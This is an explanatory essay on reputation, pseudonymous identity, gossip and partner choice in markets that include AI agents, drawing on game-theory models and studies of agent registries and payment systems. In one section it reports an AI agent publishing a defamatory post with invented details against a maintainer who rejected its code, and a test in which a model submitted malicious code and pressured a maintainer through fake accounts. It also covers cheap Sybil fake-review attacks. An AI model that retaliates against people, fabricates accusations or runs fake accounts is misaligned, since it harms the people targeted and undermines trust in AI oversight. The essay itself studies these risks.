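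Friedman and Resnick had already described how to issue such a name in private, and explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. Alice writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. An intermediary confirms that Alice has not had a pseudonym before and signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which Alice takes out and shows to others as proof.

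The intermediary knows that Alice has a pseudonym but not which one. Computers can do the same with encryption. Players in the model then cooperate only with players who have certified names. Newcomers no longer have to pay dues, because a certified newcomer cannot be a returning cheat.

People can weaken this protection by lending or selling their credentials. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to let others use their true identity. But for a fraudster, the price of a borrowed credential is just part of the cost of a reset. In the example with β at 0.95, a controller that can rebuild a full reputation within a year will keep cheating unless each reset costs at least about $14,800, and some people would surely sell their credentials for less.

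Privacy depends on how widely each name applies. If one name covers every auction site, a cheat on one site is known on all the others. But a member of an Alcoholics Anonymous group may not want comments there linked to anything else. Friedman and Resnick therefore expect people to want separate names for sensitive activities, although a cheat expelled from one activity could then start again in another. Rules requiring real names go further and have met strong resistance. *Let's verify real people, not real names* (2015) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and its allies urged Facebook to drop its real-name policy, as Google Plus had done a year earlier.

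People without recognised documents could lose the most. The envelope scheme assumes that everyone already has a digital key tied to their true identity, and someone without papers may have no way to get one. That person would be worse off than under dues, where newcomers who meet their dues become trusted veterans, because under the envelope scheme others refuse to cooperate with an uncertified name however long its good record is. Ford and Strauss suggest "pseudonym parties", gatherings where each attendee gets one virtual persona. In principle, these could work without documents, but they would still exclude anyone unable to attend.

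## Can AI agents corrupt gossip or turn it against those who exclude them?

An agent that cannot change its name can still try to manipulate its reputation. It can arrange false praise for itself, or spread false accusations against honest rivals and people who refuse to deal with it. People did both long before AI, but language models have made convincing text much easier to produce, and one controller can run many accounts.

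### How much falsehood a reputation can survive

Indirect reciprocity needs donors to know enough records (q > c/b), but that condition takes the records to be true. Suppose instead that a cheat's record falsely shows a helper with probability f, and a helper's record falsely shows a cheat with probability a. Donors still know a recipient's record with probability q and refuse anyone whose record is bad. A cheat then goes without help with probability q(1 − f), and a helper with probability qa. Helping others therefore raises the chance of getting help by q(1 − f − a), and each act of help is worth b. Since helping costs c, it is the better policy only when

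q(1 − f − a) > c/b.

With b at 5, c at 1 and q at one half, f and a must add up to less than 60%. The table gives average earnings for one turn as donor and one as recipient:

| Cheats falsely praised (f) | Helpers falsely accused (a) | q(1 − f − a), which must exceed 0.2 | A helper earns | A cheat earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.35 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.15 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
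| 10% | 60% | 0.15 | 2.50 | 2.75 |

Helping is still the better policy in the second row, but not in the last two. False praise and false accusations weaken the incentive equally, but false praise leads donors to waste help on cheats, while false accusations deprive honest people of help they have earned. Better-informed donors can only partly make up for this. If they knew every record, helping would still be the better policy with f and a adding up to almost 80%, but at 100% a record would carry no information.

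An average rate of false praise can also hide the cases that matter most. Whether a controller gains by cheating depends on f for its own agent. If it can forge nearly every report about that agent, f is close to 1, and cheating is the better policy even if everyone else's record is accurate. It could do this, for example, through a Sybil attack, in which a single controller uses many false identities to distort a system such as ratings.

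### Reviews for a few cents or less

The ERC-8004 registry shows how cheap such an attack can be. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every entry made in the registry on three blockchains from its launch in early 2026 until 13 May, including about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 feedback records. Each record contains the reviewer's account, a number, and optional labels for what the number measures. Proof that the reviewer paid the agent is also optional. A third part of the standard, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet in use.

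A new account needs some currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it a first payment. Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by flagging reviewers whose first payments led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
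| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with any feedback left after removing it | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The largest groups of reviewers with shared funding rated one agent after another, giving the same scores with the same labels. This suggests common control, because independent customers would be unlikely to do it. Shared funding alone does not prove common control, since a company that paid its customers' first fees would produce the same funding pattern. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

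The costs in the last row are so low because one record is usually enough. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, with practically no limit on the size of a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Even if the registry capped scores at 100, one extra perfect score would lift the median agent above 90. On Base, the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of the attack.

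Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a similar statistic, which a single extreme score cannot move far. But if accounts are this cheap, an attacker can also outvote the honest reviewers. Controlling the median of 1,552 honest scores would take about as many fake ones, which would cost a little over $4 at Base's prices. The researchers therefore also want the registry to limit each funder's influence, ask for evidence of a real transaction, and make influence more expensive where more money is at stake.

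The registry's only current rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or operator cannot rate it, and the owner can get around this by opening another account. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of feedback came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Because the reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach evidence, Xiong and colleagues checked payment histories on Base and found that 93.8% of the reviewers there had never made the type of transfer that most such purchases would require.

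Honest feedback is also hard to use, because reviewers don't share a scale. Some rate agents out of 5, others rate them out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars, so a perfect 5 out of 5 can lower an agent's average.

These findings do not show that cheats used the registry to rob anyone. Between 3% and 15% of the registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and declared a service, so many of the fake reviews may concern agents that do nothing. The flagged reviews also did not always help the agents they rated. Among agents that also had other feedback, they raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The standard's designers expected buyers to rely on other services to pick out credible reviewers, rather than on the raw average, but Xiong and colleagues report that these services do not exist yet.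 Until they do, a cheat can bring its own f close to 1 for less than six cents.

### An agent attacks the person who refused it

False reports are especially damaging when they target the people who do the excluding. In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its work, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw and had proposed a change to make the code faster. Shambaugh turned it down because the project requires a human who understands each change. He had also set this task aside as practice for new programmers, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself.

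The agent responded on 11 February with a blog post of about 1,100 words. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's contributions to the project, and accused him of hypocrisy because he had submitted speed improvements too. It claimed he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his territory. It presented invented details as fact and used personal information it had found online. The developer Willison (2026) reports that the agent also posted a link to the attack in the project's discussion and told Shambaugh that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online, and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

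The post blurred the theorists' distinction between justified and unjustified refusals. Shambaugh had refused for reasons that the project's members could check, but someone who read only the agent's version saw a man turning away useful help out of spite. By Shambaugh's estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link to its blog instead of reading his account or the original discussion. This is one person's impression, not a survey, but it fits a laboratory finding by Okada and colleagues that students often skipped the information that would have told them whether a refusal was justified.

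The news site Ars Technica then published a story about the incident containing quotations that a reporter's AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thinks reputation worked as it should here, since readers knew whom to blame and the site had a good name to protect. The agent's controller, by contrast, was still unknown.

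The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator says they told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog about its work, and otherwise sent it only short messages. When the agent reported comments on its proposals, they usually told it to reply without asking them. They say they neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand, and that they told the agent to act more professionally after people complained. They left it running for six more days.

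The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a programming god and included instructions not to back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the line about not backing down had first appeared. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

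Nobody can verify this statement. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The agent's public activity supports the first explanation. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, after research that would have taken a person much longer. But the operator could have sent it messages at any time and released no full record of them. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent as the story spread, so people could profit from the attention, though Shambaugh suspects that outsiders were behind it.

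Whichever explanation is right, the attack made refusing an agent riskier. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked, had removed his personal data from brokers' lists, and could spend hours writing a reply the same day. The operator stayed anonymous and risked very little. In Sasaki and Uchida's five-person example, a lone excluder gains overall if expelling someone takes less than 0.5 from the excluder's payoff. If it normally takes 0.1, but one expulsion in ten provokes an attack that takes another 5, the average loss rises to 0.6. Retaliation could therefore discourage exclusion even if most excluded agents never retaliate.

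An agent with several accounts can make its complaint look like public opinion. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. People are right to take a complaint more seriously when several others repeat it, and fake accounts exploit this. As in a vote to expel someone, agreement means little unless people judge independently, and a single controller may be running all the accounts.

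### When agents gossip about one another

AI agents can also use gossip to defend themselves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a donation game in which no two agents met twice. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own long-run earnings. In one version, the recipient could tell everyone what the donor had done, in a message whose tone ranged from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors helped:

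| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Cooperation rose with every model, but by widely varying amounts. Zhu and colleagues show mathematically that gossip can sustain cooperation if players give enough weight to the future, but universal defection is also an equilibrium, so gossip doesn't guarantee cooperation. When the agents knew the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, most of those running on reasoning models refused to help even with gossip, much as Cinyabuguma's students cut their contributions in the final period.

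The researchers then added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In a harder test, two attackers never helped, falsely praised each other and accused the honest agents of defecting. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers. The honest agents compared the reports with their own experience, gave less weight to accusations that did not fit it, and stopped helping the attackers. In another version, where donors could lie about their own conduct, agents running on weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have helped, and ended up with less as a result.

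These results show that a group can survive some organised lying, but under easier conditions than those in an open market. There were only two liars, and they could not add fake witnesses. Reports about an act came from its recipient, whereas anyone with a new account can review an agent on ERC-8004. The honest agents could also check gossip against their own dealings with the accused, which a buyer in a large market can rarely do. Each main result rests on five runs per model, in which an agent had only four turns as donor, and no people took part.

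The wording of the gossip also seems to have mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even then, some models cooperated less than they had with full messages. Reviewers on ERC-8004 have a similar problem because they enter numbers without agreeing on what the numbers mean.

### Making false praise expensive

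*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rating system that a crowd of fake accounts cannot easily inflate. It is based only on payments, not reviews. When a buyer in a large market has no experience of a seller, the system rates that seller by how much it earns from customers who also pay the sellers the buyer already uses.

Suppose Alice's agent has paid $4 to a translation service. Bert has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to a data provider that Alice doesn't know. Claire has paid $1 to each. In one version of Anduin, each fellow customer adds to the data provider's rating for Alice the smallest of three amounts: what Alice paid the translation service, what the fellow customer paid it, and what the fellow customer paid the data provider. Bert therefore adds 4 and Claire adds 1, which gives a rating of 5.

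A fraudster could create a customer that pays the translation service one cent and the fraudster's own agent $1,000. The fraudster keeps the $1,000, but this customer adds only one cent to the agent's rating. A hundred such customers would add $1, and the fraudster would have to pay the translation service $1. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fraudulent provider's rating can never exceed what its controller has spent at the buyer's existing providers, however many identities the controller creates.

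They tested the idea on records of x402, a payment system for AI agents. The data covered 66 million payments worth $6.1 million over 157 days in 2026. The researchers took 813 buyers who had recently started using a new provider, and checked how often each rating method had put that provider first in the buyer's list. They also calculated what it would cost a fraudster to reach first place in all 813 lists:

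| Basis of the rating | Put the buyer's next provider first | Cost of first place in every list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Money spent by fellow customers | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin, best version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The $217,539 figure for counting all customers is so high because a few providers have enormous numbers of transactions. A place among the top 25 would cost only $310 under that method. Under Anduin it would cost $554, so Anduin's advantage is much smaller if buyers consider more than the first name on the list. The protection also varies between buyers. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in three months, but reaching the top of the biggest spender's list would cost just $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent.

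A more basic weakness is that payments don't show whether buyers were satisfied. Ramji and colleagues assume that honest buyers get real service for their money. If an agent takes money from 50 genuine customers and delivers nothing, those payments still raise its rating among people who use the same providers as the victims. Repeat purchases would be better evidence, but 51% of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment. The researchers also tested counting the days on which a customer had paid, which predicted buyers' choices slightly better and would force a fraudster to wait as well as pay. Buyers with no payment history see no ratings, and a new provider has no rating until somebody pays it.

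*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits losses instead of trying to identify the cheat. Each agent trusts others up to a set amount of money. A payment can go ahead only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller, with enough unused trust at every link. If honest agents trust a fraudster's accounts up to $20 in total, the fraudster can never put more than $20 of their money at risk at once, even with 10,000 identities. A payment ties up the trust along its route until the buyer reports on the service. A good or neutral report releases that trust, while a bad report permanently uses it up, so a victim's experience counts against the cheat, unlike in Anduin.

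Attackers could abuse this rule by buying from honest sellers and then complaining falsely, which would destroy trust between honest agents. Because they must spend money before they can complain, false accusations are no longer almost free. The damage is limited to the amount they spend multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links allowed in a chain. If a chain can have at most four links, an attacker who has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy no more than $300 of trust.

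The system has to start with a set of agents that everyone assumes are honest, and new sellers pay a fee for their first link. Processing a payment costs roughly 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is too much for the typical x402 purchase of one cent. Trust also grows as customers report good service, so a patient cheat can earn a higher limit before stealing. Gatta and colleagues analysed the same strategy, but here customers know in advance from the limit how much they can lose.

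### How language models judge a refusal

Shambaugh wondered what would happen if an employer asked a chatbot to assess him and the chatbot found the agent's post. That depends partly on whether language models can distinguish refusing to help a cheat from mere selfishness. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* reports a test of 21 models with 43,200 short descriptions. In each, one person either helped another or refused, and the model was told whether its earlier opinion of the person in need was good or bad. The model then had to label the potential helper good or bad.

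Nearly all the models approved of helping people in good standing and disapproved of refusing to help them. Most also approved of helping people in bad standing, but varied in how they judged a refusal. Some usually condemned it, as observers do under image scoring, while others usually accepted it, as under simple standing. Within most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging and disapproved of helping people in bad standing.

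To see what would follow if people adopted these judgements, the researchers simulated populations of 100 people who imitated whoever was doing well. They set the benefit of help at five times its cost and allowed for occasional mistakes. When everyone shared the same opinion of each person, the norms led to the following levels of cooperation:

| Norm | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
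| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, so people who followed their advice would cooperate about 50% to 75% of the time. Small inconsistencies could reduce cooperation further. GPT-4o's judgements were close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of people who refused to help someone in good standing, and cooperation under its norm was low.

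The ranking changed when people formed their opinions privately. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm dropped almost to zero, as the earlier results on stern judging suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which were close to image scoring, led to only moderate cooperation, but it fell less when opinions were private. Which case is more realistic depends on how people use the models. People would probably form similar opinions if they all consulted the same model about the same records, but would be more likely to disagree if they asked different models in separate conversations and each described the events in their own way. The models' verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and even more with the situation described.

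The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may judge differently, and people don't always take a chatbot's advice. But if models tend towards image scoring, an exploitative agent could damage people's reputations without lying. It could ask for help, be refused and report the refusal accurately. A controller with a hundred accounts could collect a hundred refusals from the same person. Simple standing protects that person only if observers know that the accounts belong to a cheat, and new accounts have no bad record to show this.

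Instructing the models to promote cooperation did not solve this problem. When the researchers told several models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all of those models moved towards image scoring, becoming more inclined to condemn people who refuse to help, including those who refuse to help a cheat.

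## What changes when exploitative agents are very common, very rare or hard to do without?

Refusing to deal with a cheat, or leaving one, helps only people who can find a better partner. When exploitative agents are very common, better partners can be scarce. When they are very rare, people may stop being careful about whom they deal with. If every available agent behaves the same way, switching partners doesn't help.

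### When most available partners cheat

If a share p of the people and agents looking for a partner are exploiters, someone who picks at random needs 1/(1 − p) tries on average to find a cooperator. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and a person helps each new partner once, leaves if the partner gives nothing, and stays with a cooperator for ten rounds on average. That person loses 1 unit on each failed try and gains an average of 20 from each partnership with a cooperator.

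| Exploiters among available partners | Tries needed | A cooperator averages per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.73 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.14 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.58 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.03 |

Being free to leave protects cooperators well when exploiters are moderately common. Even if half of the available partners cheat, a cooperator earns only 14% less than if none did. Earnings fall quickly once the share of cheaters rises above 80%.

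When cooperative partners are scarce, an unreliable partner can also be worth keeping. A partner who helps only half the time is worth 0.5 a round to someone who always helps. If half of the available partners are exploiters, that person should clearly leave and look for someone better. Once exploiters exceed about 91%, searching brings in less than staying. Someone who could earn 0.5 a round alone should also stop looking for partners above that level.

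Exploiters are also more common among available partners than in the population as a whole, because cooperators who have found each other stop searching. With the same numbers, if exploiters are 20% of the population, they are about 56% of those looking for a partner. An agent that contacts many people at once would raise that share further.

### People who stop taking part

Some selectors in Jiang and colleagues' experiment kept their points when they could not tell which partners to trust. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) shows that this kind of withdrawal can limit free riding even if nobody can identify the free riders.

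Their model repeatedly draws N random members of a large population for a public goods game. "Loners" decline to play and receive a fixed income σ. Cooperators each contribute 1 unit, which is multiplied by r before the players share the pot, and defectors contribute nothing. A loner earns more than a player in a group of only defectors, but less than a player in a group of only cooperators. If only one person wants to play, that person also receives σ.

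When r is 3 and there are five participants, each unit contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor. If three of the five stay out, it returns 1.5, so even a selfish player gains by contributing. A defector in the same group still earns more than a cooperator.

Cooperators can nevertheless do better on average across all groups. Hauert and colleagues give an example with r at 5 and two groups of ten:

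| Group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cooperators, 2 defectors | 3 | 4 |
| 2 cooperators, 8 defectors | 0 | 1 |
| Average over both groups | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Most cooperators are in the good group and most defectors are in the bad one. Such differences in composition are common when groups are small, even though the groups form purely by chance.

The result is a cycle. When most people cooperate, defecting earns more, so defectors spread until staying out becomes the better choice. Once most people stay out, the groups that do form are small, and cooperation spreads again. If r is 2 or less, cooperation comes in short bursts between long periods in which nearly everyone is a loner. If r is above 2, cooperators, defectors and loners rise and fall in endless cycles when people imitate higher earners in proportion to the difference in earnings.

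Averaged over these cycles, everyone earns exactly σ, the loner's income, the same as if the joint project had never existed. Withdrawal prevents a permanent collapse into defection, but the temporary collapses wipe out all the gains from cooperation. People do somewhat better if they interact only with neighbours on a grid. With σ at 1, cooperators on the grid survive whenever r is above 2 if people can withdraw, but they need an r of about 3.9 if everyone must take part. Even on the grid, average earnings fall below σ when r is low.

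Dealings between one person and one agent are less promising. According to *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, the same option to stay out leads to a population of only loners if people meet in random pairs. Cooperation recovers only when groups shrink enough to make contributing worthwhile, which pairs cannot do.

Exploitative agents may also break the cycle in larger groups. In Hauert and colleagues' model, defectors withdraw when they have no one left to exploit, but a controller whose agent costs almost nothing to run can leave it waiting. Suppose r is 3, σ is 1, and one agent joins every group and never contributes. Two cooperators who return to the game then earn 1 each, the same as by staying out, instead of the 2 each they would earn without the agent. A cooperator who returns alone earns 0.5. At least three people would have to return together to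 gain anything. This extension of the model suggests that withdrawal could last much longer if exploiters don't withdraw too.

### Enough partners and enough to do

A partner is often of little use unless there is something for the two to do together. In *Nothing better to do?*, Ecoffet, Bredeche and André (2021) simulated 100 individuals who moved freely among patches of resources that were best exploited in pairs. Individuals could see how much those already on a patch had invested in the common effort. They could not adjust their own investment to a partner's, so their only defence was to leave. Investing 5 was best for the individual, while investing 10 was best for everyone on the patch.

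Investments evolved above the selfish level only if there were at least 50 patches, enough for every pair to have its own. With fewer patches, each was already crowded and another partner was a disadvantage, so nobody gained by looking cooperative enough to attract one.

Adding partners could therefore harm cooperation. With 20 patches, cooperation evolved only with more than about two and fewer than about 40 individuals. Cooperation also fell when moving carried a penalty. It did not evolve in versions where the best group size was three or more, because one member then had less effect on how attractive the patch was.

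This matters for AI agents because adding agents is easy, but adding worthwhile things to do with them is not always easy. If 100 agents competed with 100 people for the same resources, the threshold in the model would double from 50 patches to 100. Agents that created new opportunities would have the opposite effect. The scarcer side can also behave worse without losing partners. Ecoffet and colleagues cite evidence that fish tolerate cheating by cleaner wrasse where cleaners are rare and are choosier where cleaners are common.

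### When cheats are rare

People have little reason to be choosy when almost nobody cheats. In Graser and colleagues' model, the readiness to leave could gradually disappear because it made no difference when nobody cheated. It disappears faster if being choosy has a downside, because people who aren't choosy then do better.

*Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms* (Foster and Kokko, 2006) studies this problem in partnerships between two species, such as legumes and the bacteria in their roots. The plant feeds the bacteria, which supply it with nitrogen. Plants can favour the more helpful bacteria, but in the paper's model this takes energy and may reduce the number of bacteria.

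Choosy plants did well at first, and helpful bacteria spread. Once nearly all the bacteria were helpful, plants gained little from being choosy, but choosiness still lowered their reproductive success. Less choosy plants then spread, unhelpful bacteria returned, and cooperation collapsed, first among the bacteria and then among the plants. In the example that Foster and Kokko describe in most detail, choosiness never lowered the plants' reproductive success by more than 5% on average, and lowered it by less than 2% when the bacteria stopped cooperating.

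A small, steady inflow of less helpful bacteria could prevent the collapse. In each generation, some bacteria came from an outside population of helpful and unhelpful types. Cooperation collapsed when these newcomers made up one in 100,000 of the population. At one in 10,000 it rose and fell in cycles, and at one in 100 it was stable. Foster and Kokko conclude that cheats can keep cooperation going because they make it worthwhile to choose partners.

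The same reasoning suggests that a population of generous AI agents could leave people unguarded, though nobody has tested this over the long run. Checking a partner is worthwhile when the share of exploiters exceeds the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents. If a check takes $1 worth of time and an exploiter would take $50, checking is worthwhile when more than one partner in 50 is an exploiter. If agents behave so well that the share falls to one in 500, people save money by not checking, and a new exploitative agent would find many people who have stopped.

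There is some evidence for each step. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, many of the people who could chat with GPT-5.2 seemed to cooperate whatever it did. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models the later steps with populations of AI users and AI companies. Users who rely on media reports to decide which companies to trust make it worthwhile for companies to behave well. Users who trust every company then become more common, and unsafe companies exploit them until the remaining careful users stop unsafe companies from spreading. Cooperation averaged 54% across all starting points, and from some it collapsed permanently.

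A full collapse is less likely among people than among plants. People can learn from a news report about somebody else's loss, and they continue to meet human cheats who give them reason to stay careful. Checking also remains sensible when exploiters are very rare, because the loss from a serious fraud is so large. If a check costs $1 and would prevent a $50,000 fraud, it is worthwhile when more than one partner in 50,000 is an exploiter. But people would have to know that the danger exists, and they would not learn this from years of good experience with assistants.

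### Agents that always behave the same way

In several models of mixed populations, people imitate whoever is doing well, while AI agents follow a fixed rule. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compares three kinds of AI agent in a prisoner's dilemma that each pair plays once. "Samaritan" agents always help. "Discriminatory" agents help people who cooperate and refuse those who defect, and the main version of the model assumes they can always tell which is which. "Malicious" agents always defect.

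In the donation game, a person earns c more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the partner is a Samaritan or a malicious agent. With a Samaritan, a defector earns b and a cooperator earns b − c. With a malicious agent, a defector earns 0 and a cooperator earns −c. Samaritans raise cooperation only because people sometimes copy them. Discriminatory agents change the difference in payoffs, since a cooperator earns b − c with them and a defector earns nothing.

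Which works better depends on how closely people follow success. The model measures this with a number β. At zero, people copy others without regard to earnings, and at high values they almost always copy those who earn more. In a very large population with b at 2 and c at 1, Booker and colleagues' equations imply that the agents must make up the following shares of the population before everyone ends up cooperating:

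| β | Samaritan agents needed | Discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

In general, Discriminatory agents must make up more than c/b of the population, and Samaritans more than 1 − e^(−βc). When β is high, people respond strongly to earnings, so they see that Samaritans earn less than defectors and stop copying them. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the model, also finds that cooperation increases if people can recognise the AI agents and ignore their earnings. If β is 1 for copying people and 0 for copying agents, the share of Samaritans needed falls from 63% to 48%.

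These results are less encouraging for partner choice than they look, because people in the model cannot leave a malicious agent or warn anyone about it, and the good agents would have to be very numerous. The effect of good agents also depends on who can meet whom. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) reports that agents that always cooperate increase cooperation when everyone can meet everyone else. On a grid, they usually reduced cooperation among the ordinary players, unless those players could mix cooperation and defection at random.

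Real people may not reward unconditional kindness either. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically* describes an experiment with 1,152 participants, in which people could talk with language-model agents before playing a social dilemma. The researchers gave the agents selfish, cooperative or fair personalities. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as other people did, although these agents occasionally broke their promises.

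### Teaching people to refuse bad terms

A bargaining model suggests more directly how generous agents could weaken people's defences. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of a sum and a receiver accepts or rejects it, with both getting nothing if the receiver rejects. Proposers could offer 50% or 10%, and receivers could insist on 50% or accept either. The model included 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who copied successful members of their own group and occasionally tried something new.

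Song and colleagues added agents with fixed rules. When people responded very strongly to earnings (β at 100), the number needed to make fair offers and demanding receivers the norm varied greatly:

| AI agents added | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Proposers that always offer 50% | No number was enough |
| Receivers that reject 10% | About 58 |
| Proposers that offer 50% only to receivers who insist on it | About 8 |

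Proposers that always offer 50% give it even to people who would accept less. Receivers who insist on 50% therefore gain nothing by doing so with these agents, and still lose the 10% that stingy human proposers would have given them. Selective proposers make it worthwhile to insist, because they offer only 10% to anyone who will accept it. Strict receivers make low offers unprofitable for proposers.

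A purely selfish proposer that knew the least each person would accept would follow the same rule as the selective agents, offering 10% wherever it could and 50% only where it had to. People could therefore learn from exploitation to demand better terms, much as unhelpful bacteria keep plants choosy in Foster and Kokko's model. Undemanding receivers would keep getting the low offers until they changed.

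The figure of eight agents depends on favourable assumptions. The selective agents know in advance what every receiver will accept. When Song and colleagues varied the size of the offers, the number of agents and the strength of imitation, fairness was almost complete in only about half of the combinations. A person in the model also cannot go to another proposer, so refusing a bad offer always means getting nothing.

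### When every alternative is a copy

A market can offer hundreds of agents that all run on the same model. If a flaw in that model leads one agent to exploit a customer, the next may do the same. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists shared strategies, biases and failures among the dangers of such a "monoculture", and notes that different models can resemble one another because companies train them on similar data in similar ways.

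The similarity between AI agents is easiest to measure in their mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.40 between different models and 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

To see what correlations of this size would mean for partner choice, suppose that one agent in ten would cheat a particular customer. After the customer has left a cheating agent, the chance that the next one also cheats is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is 0.1 and ρ is the correlation:

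| The next agent is | Correlation | Chance that it also cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 10% |
| A different model | 0.40 | 46% |
| A copy of the same model | 0.68 | 71% |

Cheating may be less correlated than forecasting errors, because it also depends on the controller's instructions to the agent. But the calculation shows that even a moderate correlation can remove much of the benefit of leaving.

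Choosing an agent from another company may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though the models may already have seen the answers to some of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

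*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in simulated trading decisions. More capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider did not predict similarity. The test covered only seven models, so it could have missed a small provider effect. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more agreement within companies on two much larger sets of test results. Switching companies probably helps a little, but less than you might expect from the number of brands.

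Kim and colleagues also show that similar judgements can leave rejected applicants with few alternatives. They simulated up to 20 firms that used language models to rank applicants for the same kind of job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been turned away by all 20. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview anywhere. Some of them may have been unsuitable. In another simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, similar rankings gave successful applicants a better choice of employers. But people whom the models misjudged gained little from applying elsewhere.

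If copies of a model behave alike, people can use a report about one to judge the others, including copies with new names. Gossip could then be more informative in the markets where switching partners is least useful, provided that people know which model each agent runs on.

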